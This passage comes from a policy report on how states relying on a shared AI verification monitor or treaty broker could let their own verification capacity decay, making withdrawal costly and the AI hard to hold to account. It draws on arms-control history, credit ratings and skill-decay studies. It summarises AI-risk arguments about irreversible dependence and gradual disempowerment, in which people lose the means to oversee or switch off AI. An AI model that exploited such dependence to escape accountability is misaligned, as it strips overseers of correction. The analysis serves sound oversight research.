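# How reliance on a shared AI monitor could erode states' own verification and make withdrawal too costly

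## What an AI broker would do, and why dependence on it is a worry

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States have mostly done this themselves, with satellites, intelligence services and inspectors, and have handed some of it to international bodies. Rival states might also let a single artificial intelligence (AI) system check all of them and broker terms when they disagree.

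Such a system could spare each side a good deal of expense and suspicion. But if states let their own verification services decline because they rely on the shared system, leaving it may eventually do them too much harm to be a realistic option. They would then have little means of holding the system to account.

### How states check one another today

National technical means are a state's own tools for checking a treaty from outside the other party's territory, such as satellites, seismic stations and signals interception. SALT II, the strategic arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, depended on them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) recounts that both sides observed the treaty's provisions until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it and neither side could send inspectors. Each side used satellites and other intelligence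 to watch for new construction and missile tests, and refrained from concealment that would have prevented the other from doing the same.

On-site inspection allows a closer look. New START, the US-Russian treaty that lapsed in February 2026, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. On each visit, inspectors chose one deployed missile, and the host showed them its front section with a cover over the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the total with the number the host had declared for that missile. If the host described an object as non-nuclear, the inspectors could test it with radiation detectors.

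In other cases an international body checks what states declare. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors visit the declared plants, take measurements, examine the seals and cameras left from earlier visits, and check whether the state's records match the material present. The seals and cameras maintain an unbroken monitoring record, known as continuity of knowledge. If the record lapses, later inspectors cannot establish what happened in the gap.

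Many governments can check an agency's findings against their own intelligence, so they do not have to accept them on trust. A state's national verification capacity consists of the people, sensors, laboratories, records, sources and legal powers it uses to make such checks itself.

### What the system would see, report and decide

In this report, an AI broker is an AI system that several states jointly rely on to check compliance with an agreement and to propose or settle terms between them. The part that checks compliance, the shared AI monitor, gathers and interprets evidence about every party and reports its findings. AI brokers are hypothetical, but a proposal for counting nuclear bombers shows roughly how the monitoring could work.

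Morić and Korda want the United States and Russia to keep New START's limits but give up the on-site inspections that Russia opposes. They propose replacing inspections with what they call cooperative technical means, which are steps that treaty partners agree to take so that others can monitor them from a distance, such as opening a silo door while a satellite passes. For bombers, radar satellites would watch the air bases in any weather, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the aircraft. When the sky cleared, the system would direct sharper optical cameras to read codes painted on the bombers. Human inspectors working remotely would then compare the codes with the declared locations.

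In this scheme, the AI counts and people judge compliance. Each state uses images from its own satellites or images it buys. The scheme would become a shared AI monitor only if the parties pooled their images and declarations in one system and accepted its analysis as the finding.

For a nuclear agreement, the monitor would receive satellite images, declarations, notices of movements and readings from sensors at declared sites. For an AI agreement, it would need records of where advanced chips are and what they have computed. The monitor would report a count against each limit, a list of discrepancies and some measure of confidence, and it would issue requests for clarification.

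It is harder to say how much of the underlying evidence the parties themselves would see. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements, because evidence that proves compliance may also reveal secrets. An AI broker could ease this trade-off by examining material that a state would never show its rival and releasing only the conclusion. That may be the best reason to want one, but it also means that the other parties could not check the conclusion against the raw evidence.

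As a broker, the AI would take over work that diplomats do now. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission in which the two sides discussed technical questions and disputes, and Morić and Korda want a similar body for their successor agreement. If one state alleged that its rival had loaded extra missiles, and the rival called the activity maintenance, an AI broker would weigh the evidence and propose a remedy, or impose one if the parties had agreed to that beforehand.

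One of the parties, a company under contract or an international agency could host the system, or each party could run its own copy and compare results. Dependence on the host and dependence on the system are separate problems that need different solutions. A state depends on the host if the host decides whether the state receives findings, and which data and software version produce them. It depends on the system if it has no other way to produce such findings or test them. Moving the system from a company to an international agency might solve the problem of a bad host, but it would not help a government that had dismissed its imagery analysts. A government that ran the software on its own machines could ignore the host but might still be unable to tell whether the findings were right. It would also need the other parties' data.

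### The worry as four claims

Stated in full, the worry runs as follows.

1. States that rely on the shared monitor cut their own verification capacity, and it wastes away through disuse or underfunding. The term for this loss is atrophy.
2. The capacity is slow to restore. Its rebuild time is the time from a decision to restore it until a government can rely on its findings again.
3. Leaving the broker therefore becomes costly. The exit cost is everything a state loses by ceasing to rely on the broker, including the period in which it sees less than before.
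4. Without a credible exit threat, the broker is no longer accountable. A threat to leave is credible when others believe it because leaving would be better for the state than staying on the disputed terms.

Any of these can fail while the rest hold. Governments may never make the cuts, since they would still want reconnaissance satellites for military planning and early warning. Or they may make the cuts but recover soon after. Morić and Korda describe commercial images that show detail down to 30 centimetres, compared with 10 centimetres or better for American spy satellites, and the gap is narrowing. A government that needed images quickly could buy them, but it would be harder to buy experienced inspectors or a record of where each launcher stood the year before.

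A state that is slow to rebuild its own verification could still leave the broker without much harm if an ally shares its findings or a competing monitor is available. Even if no member could realistically leave, the broker might be accountable to auditors, a court or a governing board.

Leaving the broker can also do serious harm to a state that has kept all its own verification capacity. If doing so also meant leaving the agreement, the state would lose its rival's restraint and its access to the rival's sites, however good its own satellites were. Spending on national capacity would then shorten the time the state went without adequate monitoring, but it wouldn't prevent those other losses. The erosion of national capacity is therefore only one reason leaving could be harmful, and it would be useful to know how much of the harm it accounts for.

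Another reason to assess the claims separately is that a story tends to sound plausible when each of its steps does, even if the steps are unlikely to all be true. Someone who gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24 percent.

The hopes of automation's proponents give the first step at least some support. Morić and Korda expect better satellites and automated monitoring to significantly reduce the number of visits inspectors must make to maintain continuity of knowledge. They reasonably count this as a benefit, because visits are intrusive and politically difficult. But fewer visits also mean less work for inspectors, which gives finance ministries a reason to cut their funding.

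### Proposals and talks in late 2026

Most current work on AI and verification addresses a different task, checking whether states obey rules about AI. Verifiers would check data centres and training runs, as they checked missiles under New START. The proposals rely on people, chips and records that are hard to forge, and most do not use an AI as the verifier.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted the most sweeping of them. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties would not trust one another, the plan depends on verification, chiefly by tracking the specialised chips used to train large models. A companion MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025),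 explains why so many schemes rely on counting computation. An ideal agreement might permit a system only after international approval of the case for its safety, but AI safety science is too immature for anyone to say how a verifier would check that case. The study therefore uses limits on training computation as a substitute, and finds that physical inspection can often replace technology that nobody has built yet.

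How feasible all this is depends partly on what an agreement would regulate. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that many agreements could be verifiable without speculative technical advances. Some would need only existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new infrastructure. It estimates that making rules on AI in data centres verifiable would take a few years of serious effort. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, sets out the tools: audit trails that resist falsification, hardware that attests to what a developer has run, and protection for whistleblowers. It adds that companies' self-reports do not replace outside checks.

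Engineers and advocates have since pressed for measures that governments could take soon. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, outlines equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing everything inside. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes skipping new technology and instead giving auditors comprehensive access to the major American and Chinese AI companies. Amodo, which builds verification tools, recommends in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that states combine such tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. A state that followed Amodo's advice would keep using its own intelligence services alongside the shared scheme, which bears on the argument about atrophy.

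*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the newest contribution, released by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It examines how broad goals for AI governance can become concrete claims that somebody can check, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms differ in maturity, and arrangements that both countries could accept will require more research and testing.

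Morić and Korda differ somewhat from this group. They propose verifying limits on nuclear weapons by having an algorithm analyze the evidence first. Their proposal comes closest to an AI monitor of those discussed here, though remote inspectors would still decide what the evidence means.

The official talks are much more modest. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up". Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA expected at most a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. Even that would require each government first to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then to agree with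 the other on a threshold.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). A shared monitor would require far more openness from both governments than this agreement did.

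Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, forecast layered channels between expert bodies and political institutions rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also noted that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. Reliance on a shared monitor can erode only the verification capacity a state already has. Both powers have built up that capacity over decades of nuclear arms control, but much of what AI agreements would need does not exist yet, and a state that joined a shared monitor early might never build its own.

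### The nearest published versions of the worry

Two widely discussed works from 2025 describe societies that come to depend on AI and then cannot stop relying on it. The relevant passages are about economies, armies and public administration, so applying them to a treaty monitor is an extrapolation. Their arguments are based on incentives and historical parallels, and they do not measure how quickly an institution loses a skill.

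*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states should handle very capable AI, describes how people could lose control of AI without the machines rebelling. In its scenario, people first let AI write emails and do office chores, then run projects, departments and supply chains. Work speeds up until only more AI can keep pace with it, which the paper calls self-reinforcing dependence. This leads to irreversible entanglement, in which people lose the skills they would need to take charge again and switching the systems off becomes more and more expensive, as it would be with a power grid. Armies also come to depend on AI, because a force without it would be no match for one that had it.

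The lost skills and growing difficulty of switching AI off that Hendrycks and colleagues describe correspond closely to atrophy and exit cost, but they attribute these to competition, in which whoever holds back falls behind. A shared monitor serves both rivals at once, so neither gains on the other by relying on it, and a state that kept its own analysts might even have an edge. Competition between rivals is therefore a reason to doubt that they would cut their own verification capacity. If they did, the pressure would probably have to come from budgets and competing priorities inside each government.

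*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that dependence would also reduce people's influence. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and work in the army and police. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and people can refuse. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI came to generate the revenue, do the policing and draft the laws, states everywhere would need their citizens less. Elections and oversight boards might survive, but officials reviewing an AI system's decisions might need other AI systems to understand those decisions.

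The same reasoning, applied to member governments instead of citizens and a broker instead of the state, implies that a broker remains accountable as long as its members can withhold something it needs. The parallel is loose, because governments keep their armies and budgets and control the ground on which many of the sensors stand. They could cut off a broker's data far more easily than a citizen could defy an automated police force, but they would then have difficulty seeing what their rivals were doing.

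In their chapter on the economy, Kulveit and colleagues also describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill once they expect machines to take it over, which may be well before machines can, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. If governments did the same, the damage could begin while a shared monitor was still being negotiated. A ministry that expected one within ten years would have little reason to train new inspectors now, and if the negotiations failed it would have neither the monitor nor the inspectors.

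## Why states would stop paying for their own checks

A government that belongs to a shared monitor would have to decide every year whether to keep paying for its own verification. The monitor already supplies findings, so a national programme that checks the same things can look like paying twice. Whether the programme is worth its cost depends largely on how often the monitor is wrong, which is hard to know.

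### What a second check is worth

Suppose the monitor can make one kind of serious error: it reports that a rival is keeping the agreement when the rival is cheating. A state's own check helps only if the monitor makes this error and the state notices in time. The yearly value of the check is then

(chance the monitor errs) × (chance the state catches the error) × (loss if it does not) − (cost of checking).

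In an example with invented figures, an unnoticed violation would cost a state $10 billion, and the state spends $100 million a year on analysts who would catch half of the monitor's errors. If the monitor has a 5 percent chance of a serious error each year, the analysts save the state an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $250 million a year, well above their cost. If the monitor improves until the chance is 0.5 percent, the same analysts save only $25 million a year, and a finance ministry would close the programme. The analysts break even when the chance of a serious error is 2 percent.

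On this reasoning, states cut their own checks because the monitor works well. The ministry need not be careless or naive.

However, the ministry would have to guess the error rate. If the monitor has a 5 percent chance of error each year, analysts who catch half the errors have a 78 percent chance of finding none in ten years. If the chance of error is 0.5 percent, they have a 98 percent chance of finding none. Ten years without a detected error are therefore weak evidence that the monitor is good enough to make the analysts unnecessary, but they would probably be persuasive in a budget meeting. Without the analysts, the monitor's record would look even better, because fewer people would be looking for its mistakes.

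Where evidence is this thin, governments have to settle the matter politically. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than any finding from seismology. Daley expects similar disputes over AI agreements, in which opponents present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. He is writing about whether states would sign an agreement, but the same opponents could affect budgets afterwards. A legislature that distrusted the agreement might insist on more national checking, even if the finance ministry objected to the cost.

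### Who pays for a deterrent

The monitor's error rate may be low partly because somebody is checking it, but the calculation above treats the rate as fixed. Engineers have more reason to be careful if another team may expose their mistakes, and a state that considered feeding the monitor false data would have to weigh the risk of being caught.

Suppose that checking keeps the yearly chance of error or tampering at 0.5 percent, and that without it the chance would rise to 3 percent. These figures are invented too. Without the check, the state's expected loss is 3 percent of $10 billion, or $300 million a year. With the check, the analysts catch half of the errors and tampering that still occur, so the expected loss is $25 million. The check is therefore worth $275 million a year before its cost, eleven times the ministry's estimate. Of this, $250 million comes from errors that never happen,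 which the programme could not record as catches.

Other states also get this benefit when one state pays for the check. Suppose two allies fear the same rival and face the same costs and losses. One national programme is enough to hold the error rate at 0.5 percent, and neither ally shares its findings. The table gives one ally's yearly cost, which is its expected loss plus its spending on checks.

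| | The other ally checks | The other ally does not check |
|---|---|---|
| This ally checks | $125 million | $125 million |
| This ally does not check | $50 million | $300 million |

Each ally saves $75 million a year if the other pays for the checks, but each would rather pay than have nobody check. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Two allies that talk to each other can probably agree that one will keep a programme, perhaps with a contribution from the other.

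The risk that nobody checks grows with the number of states. Suppose each state decides separately and checks with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between checking and not checking. The chance that nobody checks is then 9 percent with two states and about 26 percent with ten. Secrecy makes this worse, because governments rarely disclose what their intelligence services can do. A state could quietly cut its programme and still benefit from the belief that it was checking, and its allies might be doing the same.

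Rivals have much less opportunity to free-ride on each other. If the monitor overlooks a violation by one state, that state will not report the mistake to the other side. Both sides want to catch random faults, since a false accusation could hurt either, but neither can rely on the other to look for cheating. Free-riding is therefore mainly a risk in alliances and in agreements with many members. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would still have a strong reason to check the other.

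### The satellite agency the superpowers declined

People have hoped since at least 1967 that a shared monitor would replace national ones. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) describes a proposal from that year by Jerome Morenoff, an American lawyer, for a United Nations reconnaissance agency. Morenoff expected the agency to end states' separate surveillance programmes and so free large resources for other uses.

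In May 1978, France proposed a similar idea to the UN, an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. Only the United States and the Soviet Union then had satellites that could observe any part of the Earth they chose, and the French Government (1978) wanted to make satellite monitoring available to everyone. The agency would help monitor an arms agreement if all the parties accepted its offer, and would investigate a suspected violation if the suspected state consented.

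France planned to build the agency in three stages. It would start with a centre for processing images from states that had satellites, then add ground stations linked directly to those satellites, and finally acquire its own satellites. At first it would have depended on the two superpowers for its images, but France wanted it to have enough expertise from the start to interpret them itself.

In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to have experts study the proposed agency, with the United States and the Soviet Union among the 18 states that abstained. Most of the governments' views that the United Nations published the following year were favourable. According to Dorn, the Netherlands thought the agency could serve countries that were unable to launch satellites. Spain argued that the agency would be fully effective only if it had its own rockets, satellites and launch sites.

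The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that requiring consensus would soon paralyse the agency, while many states would refuse to be bound by votes on matters of vital security. It also argued that the agency would lack the long experience and the information from many other sources needed to interpret satellite images, and might cost as much as the entire UN budget. The agency could not realistically rely on images from member states either, because releasing them might reveal what their satellites could do and help others evade detection.

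In its reply, the United States also warned that the agency's findings would inevitably differ from governments' own findings, which would undermine public confidence in arms control. This objection assumes that governments would keep checking for themselves.

The UN's experts were more encouraging, concluding preliminarily in *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) that the gradual approach was technically feasible. They estimated that images with a resolution of 3 to 5 metres would show large weapon systems and facilities, but that identifying most types of armaments would require about half a metre. At the time, only a few national systems could provide the sharper images. None of the listed experts was from the United States or the Soviet Union.

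Their full report was the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). According to Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (1986), it found that satellites could verify disarmament treaties and that international law did not forbid the agency from using them. Even the most ambitious version of the agency, with four satellites, would cost well under 1 percent of world spending on arms each year. This need not contradict the American estimate, since the UN's budget was tiny compared with the world's military spending.

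In December 1982 the General Assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General how the agency might be set up in practice. This time the Soviet Union voted against, objecting that the agency would monitor states without any link to disarmament and that its legal status was unclear. The United States abstained again. Dorn reports that the Assembly had not formally considered the proposal since 1983.

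Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA when France made its proposal, later explained the American refusal more bluntly: "We wanted exclusive control over the data". By 1985 he thought the refusal had been a mistake. Dorn, who quotes him, was campaigning for such an agency, but Turner had supported the refusal at the time and had little reason to invent this motive. The motive points to another benefit that the budget calculation leaves out. A great power learns things from its satellites that other states do not know, and it would lose some of that advantage by sharing the images, even if the monitor never made a mistake.

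The agency was never created, so nobody can say whether its members would have cut their own programmes. The episode suggests that the states with the most capacity would be among the hardest to persuade to share it. An AI monitor that kept the images confidential might overcome some of the American objections, but a state would still have to trust whoever hosted the system.

Meanwhile, France built the SPOT observation satellite with Sweden and Belgium. Dorn attributes this to the slow growth of support for the UN agency. But according to *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981), SPOT was already in production by February 1981, before the UN's experts had finished their work, so France probably had other reasons for building it. The same article predicted that a military counterpart would follow. Funding for the planned French reconnaissance satellite was then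 cut in 1982, so budgets for national capacity can evidently shrink even without a shared monitor to rely on.

### Inspectors who rely on national intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has operated since 1957, but its member states still run intelligence services that look for secret nuclear programmes, partly because the agency needs their help.

A secret nuclear site has no declared records for inspectors to check. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors find these sites by combining their own more limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. They then investigate the sites that look suspicious.

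Baker's account of the agency's record shows why looking beyond declared sites matters. An earlier version of the inspection system focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system considerably because Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The strongest version now in wide use has had no known major failures.

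If states cut their intelligence work on nuclear programmes, the agency would receive fewer tips and would probably miss more. National capacity would therefore reduce the shared monitor's errors directly, as well as by deterring mistakes and tampering. States have an incentive to free-ride here too, since one state pays for the satellite or the spy but a tip that exposes a secret site benefits every member of the agency.

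The IAEA is therefore some evidence against the worry, because decades of shared inspections have not ended national monitoring. But this evidence is limited, because intelligence services have many other reasons to watch foreign weapons programmes and the agency was never able to replace them. An AI monitor that could find secret sites by itself, from satellite images and trade records, would compete much more directly with intelligence services.

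A monitor of AI agreements probably could not manage without such help. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. A joint secretariat would compare companies' records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. National intelligence agencies would be among the bodies carrying out much of the agreement. A government that understood this would have a reason to keep funding its agencies, because cuts would weaken the joint secretariat too.

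A shared monitor that depended on states' tips would also put smaller members at a disadvantage. States that supply tips can choose which ones to pass on, so the monitor might examine their adversaries more closely than their allies.

### What happened when investors relied on credit ratings

Investors' use of credit ratings is a civilian comparison. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and banks, insurers and pension funds can use these ratings alongside their own analysis or instead of it. Regulators encouraged this by writing ratings into their rules, such as those on how much capital a bank must hold against its loans.

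The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in major economies, concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that reliance on credit ratings had gone too far. Its *Thematic Review on FSB Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2014) explains that firms had wrongly taken the rules as giving ratings an official "seal of approval", which reduced their incentive to develop their own ability to assess credit. Relying on ratings alone also encouraged investors to act as a herd, and a downgrade could lead them to sell the same securities abruptly.

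In October 2010 the Board had published principles intended to end what it called mechanistic reliance on credit ratings. Authorities were to remove ratings from their rules wherever possible, once they had safe alternatives. Firms were to make their own credit judgements, employ people with the expertise to do so and disclose how far they used ratings. They could still use ratings as one source of information among others.

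Rebuilding in-house assessment proved slow. The Financial Stability Board (2013) reported that firms, particularly smaller ones, faced constraints in developing internal systems. In May 2014, three and a half years after the principles, its final review still listed the time needed to build these systems as one of the main obstacles. The board expected most market participants to miss the end-2015 deadline for adopting alternative standards of creditworthiness.

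Large banks and insurers tended to have their own analysts and models, while small securities firms had less money and struggled to recruit experts. All the pension funds surveyed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used ratings, and over 90 percent had formal guidelines directing them to. Many central banks had strengthened their own credit analysis. Those of India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United States indicated that they would probably go no further, mostly because they considered their existing use of ratings acceptable.

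The comparison has limits. The review does not count how many analysts firms employed before and after they came to rely on ratings, so it is weaker evidence that existing capacity declined than that firms had less reason to build more. Regulators can also order a bank to hire analysts, but no one can order a sovereign state to do so. And states should be more reluctant than investors to give up their own judgement, because a mistaken finding about a rival's weapons could endanger a state's security, whereas an investor misled by a rating loses money.

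Even so, the effect of official approval could well carry over to a shared AI monitor. If a treaty made the monitor's findings binding, an official who wanted to keep a national verification team would have to explain why the government needed a second opinion it could not act on. If the treaty instead let members challenge findings with their own evidence, the team would have an obvious purpose.

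The Board also warned authorities against replacing ratings with a small number of other measures, because firms might then all move together again. States could make a similar mistake if several governments bought images from the same company and analysed them with the shared monitor's AI model. Their separate checks would then tend to repeat the monitor's errors. In the invented example, the chance of catching an error would fall well below 50 percent, although the government would still appear to have a verification programme.

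### Which states would cut

The result of the budget calculation depends heavily on how much a state stands to lose. In the same invented example, where a $100 million programme has a 50 percent chance of catching an error, a great power with $100 billion at stake would break even if the monitor's chance of error were 0.2 percent a year. It would therefore keep checking even a very good monitor. A small state with $1 billion at stake would break even only at 20 percent, and would probably never have started such a programme.

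Great powers are therefore unlikely to give up most of their national verification capacity. They would still want their satellites for military purposes, and they value knowing things that others do not. In an agreement with a rival, they also cannot leave the search for cheating to the other side. But they might cut the capacity that has little use outside the agreement, such as inspectors, specialised laboratories and analysts who know the treaty's counting rules. A great power could then have excellent pictures of its rival's bases but too few people who could use them to show a violation.

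Many small states have little verification capacity to lose. They already depend on allies or international bodies for most of what they know about other countries' weapons, and a shared monitor might give them more information than they have ever had. It could also help them develop skills, as the national data centres under the nuclear test-ban treaty have done. The greater risk for them is that they never build their own capacity and come to depend on the monitor instead of an ally.

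The worry that states would stop paying for their own checks applies most to middle-sized states. Some have real expertise, but their programmes are small enough for a finance ministry to close, and they can expect allies to do the checking for them. If enough of these states cut their programmes, the great powers would run most of the remaining independent checks, even though theirs is the compliance other members would have most reason to doubt.

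## How verification capacity decays

A government that closes its verification programme this year will still have working satellites and experienced analysts next year. But it will lose the parts of the programme at very different speeds, and may not notice some losses until it needs those parts again.

### The parts of national capacity

The table divides national verification capacity into seven parts. The times are rough estimates that assume a state gives the part no support.

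| Part | How a state loses it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A treaty or law lapses, and the right to enter sites or demand data ends with it | At once |
| Budget line | A ministry gives the money to something else | One budget cycle |
| Analysts' skill | Analysts stop practising or move to other work | Months to a few years |
| Human sources | Informants lose their access, or stop reporting when the officer they trust leaves | Months to several years |
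| Reference data | The rival's sites and equipment change, and nobody updates the files | One to several years |
| Sensors and laboratories | Equipment wears out, and the government does not replace it | Five to twenty years or more |
| Unwritten know-how | People retire before they have taught anyone what they know | Ten to twenty years |

The rest of the programme depends on legal powers and budget lines, even though these involve no expertise. A government can restore a budget line by itself, but it needs a rival's agreement to restore a treaty right to inspect that rival's bases.

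Reference data show an analyst what a site contains and how it normally looks. Outdated data can be worse than none, because people may still trust them. During US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation that identified outdated data as the likely cause. The Pentagon's AI targeting platform still classified the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than a decade.

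Unwritten know-how is harder to list. An imagery analyst might have learned, for example, that a certain trailer tends to appear at a base shortly before a missile moves. If she never writes this down or teaches it to a colleague, the agency loses that knowledge when she leaves. Such losses may also come in clusters, because when an agency hires many people in one decade, many of them will retire around the same time.

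### A simple model

A short formula shows how upkeep affects the rate of loss. Let K be a state's capacity as a share of its original level, d the share of remaining capacity that it loses each year without upkeep, and s the share of the necessary upkeep that it still pays for. Each year the state loses dK and upkeep restores ds, so

K next year = (1 − d)K + ds.

If K starts at 1, then after t years

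K = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^t.

Capacity stays at its original level with full upkeep, falls towards zero with none, and falls towards s with partial upkeep. The table gives the results for a yearly loss of 15 percent.

| Upkeep | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| One quarter of what is needed | 58% | 40% | 28% |
| One half of what is needed | 72% | 60% | 52% |

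The 15 percent rate is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Without upkeep, a yearly loss of 5 percent would leave 60 percent of capacity after ten years, while a loss of 30 percent would leave 3 percent.

A government could measure the real rate of decay by testing its analysts every year, without the shared monitor, on images and inspection records for which the examiners already know the right answers. Some of the cases would contain simulated violations, and the examiners would record how many the analysts caught and how long they took. Several years of results from programmes with different budgets would show how fast capacity falls and how much upkeep slows the fall.

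A single rate also hides differences between the parts of a state's verification capacity. Suppose a state's satellites lose 3 percent of their value each year and its analysts' skill loses 20 percent. After ten years, 74 percent of the first and 11 percent of the second remain. The average is 42 percent, but if a finding requires both good pictures and someone who can interpret them, 11 percent is closer to what the state can do. A budget report that listed satellites and their running costs would make that capacity look much greater than it is.

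The formula also assumes that half the upkeep preserves half the capacity. That may be roughly true of a large team of analysts, but probably not of a laboratory that needs at least one working instrument and two people who know how to use it.

### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results, covering 8,719 people, on what happens when people learn a task and then stop practising it. Researchers had typically tested people straight after training and again after a period without practice. Arthur and colleagues expressed the loss in standard deviations, which compare the fall in the average score with the usual spread of scores between people.

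The average loss across all results was just under one standard deviation. For gaps of more than a year, the paper's abstract reports a loss of 1.4 standard deviations, but its detailed results show about 1.3, based on only three results and 275 people. If scores followed a bell curve, a loss of 1.3 would leave the average person scoring lower than about 90 percent of the group originally did.

Performance fell more on mainly mental tasks than on physical ones, with losses of 1.15 and 0.75. The gap was wider between tasks scored for accuracy and those scored for speed, with losses of 1.00 and 0.32. Interpreting images and records is mental work in which accuracy matters most, so this evidence suggests it is among the skills that decay faster.

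The effect of time is much less clear. People lost about 1.0 standard deviation after gaps of one to seven days but about 0.65 after gaps of one to three months, probably because the researchers used different tasks. Half of the results came from gaps of one to seven days, and 88 percent came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results from research relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

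A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports about skills that involve some physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If the loss continued at a constant percentage rate, it would be about 72 percent a year for accuracy and 47 percent a year for speed.

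That is several times the 15 percent in the model, but the people in these experiments had usually learned one task and then dropped it completely. An analyst who moved from treaty work to another imagery desk would keep practising most of her skills. The 15 percent rate may therefore be too low for a specialist who stops work altogether and too high for a whole programme, which also includes satellites and archives.

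### Analysts who keep working with AI

States might keep their analysts but let them use the shared monitor's results, so the analysts would still practise while software did part of the searching. Doctors who perform colonoscopies have worked in a similar way for several years. They look for growths in the bowel on a video screen, and software can mark suspicious areas as they appear.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that caused concern about this arrangement. Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some examination days but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

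The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou nevertheless urges caution, because the study compared two periods without a control group and the patients in them differed. Some differences should have raised detection slightly in the later group, such as its having more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Other differences may have lowered it. The time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument could have had a large effect, but the study did not report it. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the fall was not statistically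 significant.

The best follow-up so far found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

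The six experienced doctors found a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI had helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but they found no lasting gain or loss in either group. The results are still compatible with a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors included odds of finding a polyp up to 24 percent lower after AI than before.

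A Japanese hospital had earlier installed the software in half its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) tracked detection there for three years and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the software was installed got better. The study covered only one hospital and excluded examinations by novices.

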